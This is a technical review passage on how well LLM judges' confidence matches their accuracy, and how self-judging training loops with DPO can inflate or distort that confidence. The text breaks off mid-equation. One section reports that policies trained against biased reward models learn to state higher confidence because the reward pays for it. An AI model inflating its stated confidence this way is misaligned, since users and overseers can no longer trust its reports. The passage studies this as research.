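# Calibration in models trained on their own preference judgments

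## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated about its own comparisons?

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the output of another. The judge reads a prompt and two answers and decides which answer is better. Developers can use these decisions, called preference judgments or verdicts, to rank competing systems or to train models, including the judge itself. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its verdicts are right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Wrong verdicts matter more in training than in ranking because the model learns from them.

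In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) illustrate a problem with models that learn from their own verdicts, using two answers to a request for a fun do-it-yourself weekend project. One answer proposes a macramé plant hanger, and the other a photo display made of reclaimed wood, string and clothespins. People found both answers good and had trouble choosing. A model picked one answer, then the other, then the first again at successive rounds of its training. A pick alone doesn't show whether the model should have been 95% confident in it or 50%.

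In a self-judging loop, one model acts as both the policy, which writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge, which scores or compares them. Training then makes the best answer (the winner) more likely and the worst (the loser) less likely, and the updated model repeats the process on new prompts. Self-rewarding training works this way, and constitutional training gives the judge a written list of principles to apply. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models with about 7 billion parameters wrote five answers to each of about 21,000 prompts, which were spread over the rounds. Humans supplied about 3,400 example answers at the start and no preference labels after that.

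### From a comparison to a training signal

Most of this work turns comparisons into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and lets the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.90.

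The scores can come from a separate reward model, but they don't have to. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy already contains a score of its own. This implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become under the trained model than it was under a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

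$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far training may move the trained model from the reference model. The difference in brackets is the answer's log-ratio. The full expression has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

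Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and raises the probability that the recorded winner $y_w$ beats the recorded loser $y_l$. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each training step pushes the winner's likelihood up and the loser's down, and the push is stronger the higher the loser's implicit reward is relative to the winner's. The label records only which answer won, so a pair that the judge found nearly equal counts as much as a pair with an obvious winner. Rafailov and colleagues designed the loss for human preferences, where the fitted probability estimates how often people would choose one answer over the other. When the labels are a model's own verdicts, that probability estimates how often the model would make that choice.

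### Four readings of a judge's confidence

A verdict is a single letter, A or B, and the confidence behind it has to come from somewhere else. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare three readings:

- **Token probability.** Take the scores that the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token, convert them to probabilities that sum to one, and keep the larger.
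- **A stated number.** Ask the judge to report its confidence along with its verdict.
- **The share of repeated samples.** Put the same question ten times with some randomness in the output, and count how many of the ten replies match the majority.

For a model trained with DPO, a fourth reading is the implicit-reward margin, the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the model's implicit rewards. It needs no judging prompt.

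These numbers can differ even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a judge replies with one letter and no reasoning, and its token probability for A is 0.70. Tian and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates any lean the model has, so about 77% of the replies would be A. Small samples also inflate confidence. A judge that tossed a fair coin would show an average majority share of 0.62 over ten tries, since the larger side can never fall below five. The implicit-reward margin depends on $\beta$, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their probability formula but set to 0.1 in training. A difference of 2.2 between the two log-ratios therefore gives a probability of 0.90 by the formula and 0.55 at the training value, with the same winner.

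Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a judge's confidence in two ways on the same 490 comparisons and checked both against reference labels. In the group where the token probability for answer A averaged 0.98, A won 61% of the time. In the group where the probability the judge stated in words averaged 0.88, A won 76% of the time. Both measures were too high, the token probability by much more. Most token probabilities were also close to 0 or 1. Landesberg suggests that the token probability reflects the judge's confidence after it has already committed to a bare letter, while asking for a probability makes the judge consider its doubt. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

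Two ways of measuring a model's preference can also pick different winners. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds of self-rewarding and compared its prompted verdicts with the winners by implicit reward. The two disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third, about the 50% expected by chance. These results don't show which of the two was right more often.

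### Scoring the confidence

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\big|$$

$N$ is the number of verdicts, and $n_k$ is the number in bin $k$. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that revise their own answers, uses ten bins, each 0.1 wide. It measures confidence in answers, though, and a model can be calibrated about its answers without being calibrated about comparisons between them.

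The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Some developers use such rules as training rewards for that reason.

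Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 0.9 confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15 in the first group and equals it in the second. Each group holds half the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.075. At 0.9 confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for each right verdict and 0.81 for each wrong one, and the group's average is 0.21. At 0.6, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, and the group's average is 0.24. The Brier score is the average over all 200 verdicts, 0.225.

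Suppose the judge gave every verdict the same confidence, 0.675, which is its base rate of 135 right verdicts in 200. All the verdicts would fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE would be zero. But a constant confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to keep and which to send to a human. The table compares this judge with the original one and a corrected one that reports 0.75 where the original reported 0.9. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all.

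| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.59 |
| 0.675 every time | 0 | 0.219 | 0.50 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes the corrected judge from the useless one, although the useless judge also scores slightly better on it than the overconfident one.

A judge's confidence can be fairly well calibrated on average and still not show which of its verdicts are wrong. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Its verdicts matched the human choice 80% of the time. When confidence was measured by token probability, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.138 and the AUROC was 0.735. When the model stated its confidence in the same verdicts, the ECE fell to 0.073, but the AUROC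 fell to 0.472. A developer who looked only at ECE would choose stated confidence, even though it did no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. Stated confidence doesn't always have the lower ECE. For Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, another set of human-labelled pairs, its ECE was 0.213, against 0.107 for token probability.

Tian and colleagues measured GPT-4o's ECE on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. The ECE was 0.39 using stated confidence, 0.47 using repeated samples and 0.45 using token probability. These three settings query the model differently, so the verdicts may also differ between them. Badshah and colleagues keep the verdicts fixed, so their comparison is cleaner evidence that the choice of confidence measure matters.

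A judge's confidence can also depend on the order of the answers. If it gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being better when that answer comes first, but 0.3 when it comes second, some of the 0.9 came from a preference for the first position. Badshah and colleagues average the two probabilities, which here gives 0.6. For Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench, their version of this averaging cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.210 to 0.104 and raised accuracy from 76% to 81%.

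A judge can be overconfident when the longer answer wins and underconfident when the shorter one does, yet still have a low ECE because the errors cancel. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore measures the gap between confidence and the human preference rate within groups of comparisons, and reports the worst gap at any confidence level.

### Right about what?

A calibration score compares a model's confidence with an outcome, and for a preference judgment there are three possible outcomes to use. The first is verified correctness, where an answer key or a program test determines which answer is better. The second is the share of people who prefer each answer. The third is the model's own later judgment of the same pair, when it sees the pair again, in the other order, or after another round of training.

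A judge can do well when scored against human votes and poorly when scored against verified answers, or the reverse. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges against both in *Reliability without Validity*. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with expert human judgments on 84% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, but chose the correct answer on only 66% of JudgeBench comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% on MT-Bench and 96% on JudgeBench. These figures measure accuracy, but they show why a claim of calibration has to specify what the judge is scored against. A Llama judge that always reported a confidence of 0.84 would be calibrated on MT-Bench and 18 points overconfident on JudgeBench.

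Predicting one's own behaviour is a separate skill that researchers can measure on its own. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about what they would output, such as the second character of a reply or whether they would take the more wealth-seeking option. GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 33% to 49%. Models also predicted their own behaviour more accurately, and with better calibration, than other models trained on records of that behaviour did. The tasks were short and didn't include comparisons of two answers.

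Even perfect self-prediction doesn't show that a judge is calibrated against the other two targets, correctness and human votes. Suppose a judge always picks whichever answer comes first, an example that Norman and colleagues also use. It can predict its next verdict with 100% confidence and never be wrong, so its ECE and Brier score against its own later verdicts are both zero. But if the correct answer comes first in half the pairs, the judge is right only half the time at 100% confidence, so its ECE and Brier score against correctness are both 0.5. It does equally badly against human votes, provided the order is random and people choose by content.

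Real judges show milder versions of this problem. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for test–retest reliability, yet their choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found something similar for scores given to single answers. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its exact scores more often than Qwen2.5-7B (97.3% against 92.3%) but tracked human ratings less well. Judges can also be inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases.

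### When 0.5 is the right answer

If a hundred people voted on the plant hanger and the photo display and split 50–50, a judge that reported 0.5 would be exactly right about the votes. With each vote as a separate outcome, a report of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, the best possible, while a report of 0.9 gets 0.41. A better judge would still report 0.5 here, but on a mathematics problem with an answer key, 0.5 means that the judge hasn't identified the correct answer, and a better judge would report a number closer to 0 or 1.

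Forced verdicts hide near-ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges often name a winner even when their own average scores for the two answers barely differ. Common ways of scoring calibration also hide near-ties, because they count the majority choice as the correct label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a task in which 100 people labeled whether one sentence follows from another. They constructed an oracle that reports the exact share of votes for each label. Its top choice always matches the majority label, but its confidence is often well below 1, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier scored 0.14, which made it look better calibrated than the oracle. The same problem arises with pairs of answers. When people split 60–40, the oracle reports 0.6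 but is scored as right every time, so it looks underconfident.

Scoring confidence against the individual votes or their shares avoids this problem. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) comes close to doing this. It converts the gap between a judge's two scores into a probability and checks that probability against people's choices. Most of the judges it tested were roughly calibrated after this conversion was fitted. But like Badshah and colleagues, it leaves human ties out of the check, which removes many of the pairs for which 0.5 would be the best report.

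There is some evidence that a judge can be less sure about comparisons on which people disagree more. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a judge estimated which answer a student with a given profile would prefer, and the paper's two authors labelled 204 of the comparisons themselves. They agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least sure and 82% where it was most sure. Two people who each pick the favourite with probability 0.9 would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so 82% is the agreement we would expect where a judge's confidence is 0.9 and calibrated. The sample is small, and neither labeller was a student of the kind described.

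Human votes also depend on who is voting. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined comparisons where the majority of experts disagreed with the majority of paid crowd workers. The judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agreed with the crowd on 46% of them and with the experts on 34%. On such pairs, a judge calibrated to the crowd's votes will be miscalibrated to the experts' votes.

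## How trustworthy is a model's confidence before it trains on its own verdicts?

Pretraining and preference training shape a model's confidence before a self-judging loop starts training it on its own verdicts. Researchers first measured that confidence on the answers models write, and later on the verdicts models give as judges.

### Models grading their own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave to the letters matched how often those letters were right. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt included a few worked examples. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse,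 because the models chose that option too rarely.

The models then graded their own answers. After answering a question, a model saw the question and its answer again and chose "True" or "False". Its probability for "True" served as its confidence that the answer was correct. This probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no examples, but reasonably well calibrated when it contained twenty. The examples did less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own attempts before it graded one also helped, more so on short answers than on code and maths problems.

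Models of every size had more trouble telling right from wrong in their own answers than in answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Either would be a problem for a loop in which the model grades only its own output.

The paper also briefly covers models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the policy's answers. These models seemed badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. For a choice between two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.76 and the preferred option stays the same. RLHF had therefore mostly exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information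 in it. According to the paper, heavier training might do damage that a temperature can't undo.

All of these results concern calibration, but for single answers rather than for comparisons.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

RLHF can also change the confidence that a model states in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced part of this effect to the reward model. They compared two copies of the same RewardBench answer that differed only in a random confidence score added at the end, which was high (7 to 10) in one copy and low (0 to 3) in the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for answers that the dataset marks as worse. The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO showed the same bias, which matters here because many self-judging loops use DPO.

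A policy that trains against such a reward can earn more by stating higher confidence. On a set of common-sense questions, models stated a wide range of confidence levels before preference training and mostly high ones after it. Ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF) has a less clear effect on calibration than Leng and colleagues suggest. They report that it makes calibration worse, but it lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on four of six datasets when the model answered directly, without reasoning first.

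Calibration worsened when some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. Llama3-8B's ECE rose on five of the six datasets, including from 0.46 to 0.55 on TruthfulQA, and its AUROC fell on all six. This fits the proposed cause, since a reward model can only reward high confidence scores if the policy writes some. The best evidence is another run that used the same kind of prompts but a corrected reward model, trained to prefer high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. In that run, ECE fell below its starting level on all six datasets. Leng and colleagues measured confidence in answers, so whether the effect carries over to verdicts is an open question, though it would be surprising if it didn't.

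### Judges on fixed benchmarks

Tian and colleagues measured the calibration of 14 judges on JudgeBench. The table shows six of them, with accuracy taken from the runs in which the judge's output included its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
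| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on 36% of the pairs, and its ECE from repeated samples was almost as large, as happens when a judge gives the same verdict nearly every time it is asked about a pair, right or wrong. The figures for the weakest judges are harder to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B was right on 42% of the pairs and Mistral-Nemo on 20%, both below the 50% expected from chance, and the paper doesn't explain why. If it counted unusable replies as errors, for example, the ECE of these judges would overstate how wrong their actual verdicts were.

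Newer judges do much better on the same pairs. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language-model judges for a verdict and a probability. GPT-6 Astra was right on 93% of the JudgeBench pairs. When its confidence was 0.9 or higher, it was wrong on only 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs and 3.5% of RewardBench pairs, so its high confidence was justified on these pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 87% of the JudgeBench pairs, but its confidence was 0.9 or higher in about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts, compared with a quarter for GPT-6 Astra.

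A judge's confidence can exceed its accuracy by much more when it can't work out the answer from what it sees. Li and colleagues also had three judges decide whether general answers contained made-up claims, with no reference text to check them against. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, about the same as guessing, at an average confidence of 0.96. GPT-4.1 mini agreed 54% of the time at 0.94. The test covered only 200 verdicts, all on single answers, but a gap of 40 points is far larger than any the strong judges show on JudgeBench. Loops that train on open-ended writing may be closer to this case than to the benchmark pairs.

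How well calibrated a judge looks can also depend on the difficulty of the benchmark. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that judges are so accurate on RewardBench that their overconfident statements look calibrated.

Simple prompt changes can reduce some of this overconfidence. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied verdicts on single answers, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. The new prompts warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to reason before deciding, in one version by arguing both sides. They cut a version of ECE from 0.089 to 0.038 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a group of older models, including GPT-4o, lost accuracy.

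*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* fits a judge's scores to human votes. This also works for most judges, though Qwen3.5-27B stayed overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. But a correction that suits one task can fail on another. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures for JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. The fitted temperature was 0.65 for RewardBench, which makes confidence more extreme, and 2.15 for JudgeBench, which makes it less extreme. Both corrections made the probabilities worse on new pairs. This may be because the fits used few examples, but it is still a reason not to expect one temperature to work everywhere, even though one nearly did in 2022.

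### The order of the options

A low ECE can hide a judge's dependence on which answer comes first. Suppose a judge reports 80% confidence on every pair, but is right 95% of the time when the better answer comes first and 65% of the time when it comes second. If each order is equally common, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is 15 points too low in the first case and 15 points too high in the second.

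JEV's accuracy depends slightly on the order in which it sees the two answers. On JudgeBench, Li and colleagues found that it was right on 82% of pairs when the better answer came second and 76% when it came first. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy differed by less than a point between the two orders. JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs when the order was reversed, and only three of those had a confidence of 0.9 or more. For JEV, low confidence was therefore a good warning that the verdict might depend on the order.

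Badshah and colleagues average a judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses and use a filter to accept only the verdicts with the highest average confidence. The filter kept the error rate among accepted verdicts just under a 10% target and accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. A self-judging loop can use the averaging because it requires twice as many queries but no labels, although labels are still needed to choose a cut-off that guarantees a given error rate.

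### Preference for one's own text

Judges may also favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight, and three models had negative differences. The measure's weakness is that people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the decided pairs, so an unsure judge that had only learned what good answers usually look like would also lean towards GPT-4.

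Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from answer quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. The researchers kept only pairs of answers with scores within 0.25 of each other. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with these similarly scored rivals, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

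Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.23.

Greater capability didn't reduce the bias. Thirteen of the models could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and only three fell in between. The quality of a model's own answers had no clear relation to its bias either. Yang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that stronger models often have a larger self-preference.

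In this study, "equally good" means equally good according to two other language models. When three experts grouped answers by quality, their groupings matched the models' on 80% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. The baseline averages over all the rival models' answers. It corrects for how decisive a judge is, but not for a judge's general preference for the style it writes in.

Other studies disagree about how strongly judges favour their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that judges often pick their own wrong answers because the question is hard, and would do the same for another model's answer. When it used answers from similarly capable models as a baseline, self-preference on a set of maths problems fell by 99% on average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference. *The Judge Is Not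 Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in all eight judges it tested, which ranked eight answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judges with human labels and unrelated judges, also found that most judges favour their own model or its relatives. Many models probably do have a self-preference, but its size, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model and the measure.

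Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour text they find probable. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower the more probable a model finds a text. Most of the judges they tested chose the lower-perplexity answer more often than people did. For most of them, the tendency was about as strong when another model had written the answer. On this account, a judge can favour its own writing without recognising it, because that is the text it finds most probable.

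The evidence is a correlation, and it leaves out GPT-4, the most biased model in their study, because its perplexities weren't available. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain why nine models in the study by Yang and colleagues marked their own answers down. Those models presumably find their own text familiar too, so something else must outweigh familiarity in their verdicts.

### Why shared errors matter more than random ones

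In a self-judging loop, the model has usually written both answers, so recognising its own text wouldn't help it choose between them. A preference for probable text would still affect its choice, because one answer is nearly always more probable than the other.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, only one answer in each pair begins with a stock phrase that the model often uses. The phrase is unrelated to quality, so the better answer contains it in half the pairs. Two judges are each right on 700 pairs and report a confidence of 0.7 every time, so both have an ECE of zero. The first judge makes its 300 mistakes at random, so answers with the phrase win about 500 times and training doesn't favour the phrase. The second judge makes all 300 mistakes in favour of the phrase, so answers with it win 800 times (500 correctly and 300 wrongly) and training makes the phrase more likely.

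More data helps when a judge's mistakes are random, because they cancel out and the correct verdicts outnumber them, but not when the mistakes all push the same way. Shuffling the answers turns order dependence into random error, since neither position is tied to a particular kind of answer, but it doesn't reduce a judge's preference for familiar text.

A policy that has learned a factual error can repeat it in its answers, and a judge with the same weights is likely to accept it, perhaps with high confidence. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would remove many random errors but leave the errors that the policy and judge share in the training data.

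A different model used as judge may share some of these errors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found that models built on Qwen favored one another in nine of 12 pairings. Li and colleagues compared JEV and GPT-6 Astra on 2,332 items where JEV was fully confident, and both were right or both were wrong on all but two items. According to the benchmarks' labels, both were wrong on about 50. But some of those labels are wrong. A person rechecked 26 items from one benchmark that both judges had apparently missed and found that the evidence didn't support the labels on 24.

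## Why would training on one's own verdicts change confidence?

A model that trains on its own verdicts gets no new facts about which answers are better. Its confidence can still change, and the change depends on how the training loop records each verdict. The loop can record only the answer the model prefers, record the model's probability that this answer is better, or draw a winner at random using that probability.

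Let $m$, the preference margin, be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. The Bradley–Terry confidence in A is $\sigma(m)$, so a margin of 0.405 gives a confidence of 0.6. If the label gives A a probability $p$ of being better, the loss for the pair and its slope are

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - p$$

Training adjusts the margin $m$ to reduce the loss, so the confidence moves towards the target $p$ and stops if it reaches $p$. Ordinary DPO sets $p$ to 1 for the recorded winner and defines $m$ as the difference between the two implicit rewards.

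### Three ways to record a verdict

A hard self-label gives probability 1 to the answer the model already favours. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(|m|)$, where $m$ is the model's margin between the two answers. Its slope shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so every step widens the margin, whether or not the verdict is right.

Wang and colleagues describe self-labelling as one half of a two-step procedure. The first step holds the model fixed and chooses the label that gives the lowest DPO loss, which always marks the answer with the higher implicit reward as preferred. The second step holds the labels fixed and trains the model to lower the loss further. They prove that the procedure converges, as expected when both steps lower the same loss, but that loss doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct.

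Each training step raises confidence by less as confidence grows, so each extra nine takes about ten times as much training. If we measure training as the learning rate times the number of steps, a pair that starts at 0.6 needs about 9 units to reach 0.9, 102 to reach 0.99 and 1,004 to reach 0.999. Pairs that start with very different confidence also end up with nearly the same confidence. By the time the first pair reaches 0.990, a pair that started at 0.9 has reached only 0.991. No single temperature can turn 0.990 and 0.991 back into 0.6 and 0.9, although a single temperature largely corrected the overconfidence of Anthropic's early RLHF models.

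Real training stops before confidence reaches 1. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, treats a pair as finished once its gradient falls below a small tolerance $\tau$. In DPO, this happens at a confidence of $1 - \tau/\beta$, where $\beta$ is a training setting. Kruzhilov estimates a tolerance of about 0.0006 for one set of runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Confidence would then stop at 0.70 with $\beta = 0.002$ and at 0.94 with $\beta = 0.01$, whether the labels are right or wrong. The formula matches only the general shape of the real runs, but it suggests that a model's final confidence can depend on $\beta$ and have little to do with the answers.

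Developers can stop the climb in confidence by smoothing the labels, for example by giving every recorded winner a probability of 0.9. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9, which is calibrated only if 90% of the winners really are better. The regularised loss that Wang and colleagues propose also smooths the labels, by an amount that depends on how well successive rounds agree. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes another option, identity policy optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss to keep log-ratios from growing without limit. With hard labels, though, IPO has the same target margin for every pair, so, like a fixed label of 0.9, it doesn't separate near-ties from obvious wins.

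A soft self-label sets $p$ to the model's current confidence, $\sigma(m)$. The slope is then $\sigma(m) - \sigma(m) = 0$, so training leaves the confidence unchanged. This is true even when many pairs share the same weights, because the slope is zero for every pair. But it requires computing the labels first and then holding them fixed. If training can also change the label, the loss becomes the entropy of the verdict, a measure of its uncertainty. Lowering that entropy moves any confidence other than exactly 0.5 towards 0 or 1.

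The third option is to draw the winner at random, giving A the win with probability $\sigma(m)$. A judge that samples its verdict at a temperature of 1 does this. The average label equals the current confidence, so the average update is zero, but the model trains on a finite sample of labels, so its confidence can still change. Suppose each round draws ten verdicts on a pair and training sets the confidence to the share that A won. A confidence of 0.6 might become 0.7 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. If A ever wins all ten or none, the confidence becomes 1 or 0, and every later draw gives the same result.

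The quantity $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the confidence in A, measures how far the model is from certainty. With ten draws per pair, it shrinks by an average of 10% per round, so about 12% of it remains after 20 rounds. With one draw per pair, a model that fits the labels exactly becomes certain after a single round. A similar loss of variety through repeated sampling is one cause of model collapse, in which models trained on generated text lose its rarer forms. Real models drift more slowly than this calculation predicts, because they learn patterns across many pairs, which averages out some of the noise. If the judge samples at a temperature below 1, the labels also lean towards the option it already considers more likely to be better.

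### The same judge under each rule

Suppose a model compares many pairs of answers. For each pair, it gives a probability of 0.6 that its preferred answer is better, and it is right on 60% of the pairs, so it starts out calibrated. The table shows where each rule leads if training continues indefinitely.

| Label | Final confidence | Final accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
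| Smoothed to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Soft | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sampled | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Training on hard labels keeps every verdict the same and makes the model certain of it. Training on sampled labels also changes some verdicts. The original favourite remains the final favourite on 60% of the pairs, and the other answer replaces it on 40%. If these changes are independent of which answer is better, the final favourite is right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the pairs. A judge that always reported 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than every rule in the table except soft labels.

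This arithmetic applies to a confidence that the loop trains directly, such as the implicit-reward margin. When a prompted judge supplies the labels, its token probabilities change only as a side effect of training, and the arithmetic doesn't show in which direction.

### An older form of the problem

Researchers training image classifiers met this problem earlier, in a method called pseudo-labelling. A classifier trains on a small set of labelled images, labels a larger set, and then trains on its own labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe how this can lead to confirmation bias, in which the classifier's mistakes become its training targets, its confidence in them rises, and it then tends to become harder to correct.

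Soft labels worked better than hard ones in this setting, as the calculation above suggests. But Arazo and colleagues also added a term that pushes each soft label towards a single class, because otherwise the network might get stuck, since a label that only repeats its current output gives it little to learn from.

Arazo and colleagues' main remedy was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and the same blend of their labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, mixup cut the error rate from 11.4% to 7.2% when 4,000 images had true labels. With only 500 true labels, the error rate was still 32%. An average batch of 100 images contained just one true label, so the network's own labels dominated its training. Arazo and colleagues therefore put a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch. A self-judging loop with no human preference labels can't do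 this. The figures also measure accuracy, not calibration.

### Sharpening

A loop can also raise confidence without asking for a verdict, by rewarding the answers that the model already finds most probable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse this as a form of sharpening. In their main setting, an answer's reward is its log-probability under the starting model, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the starting one. The best trained model under this objective is

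$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

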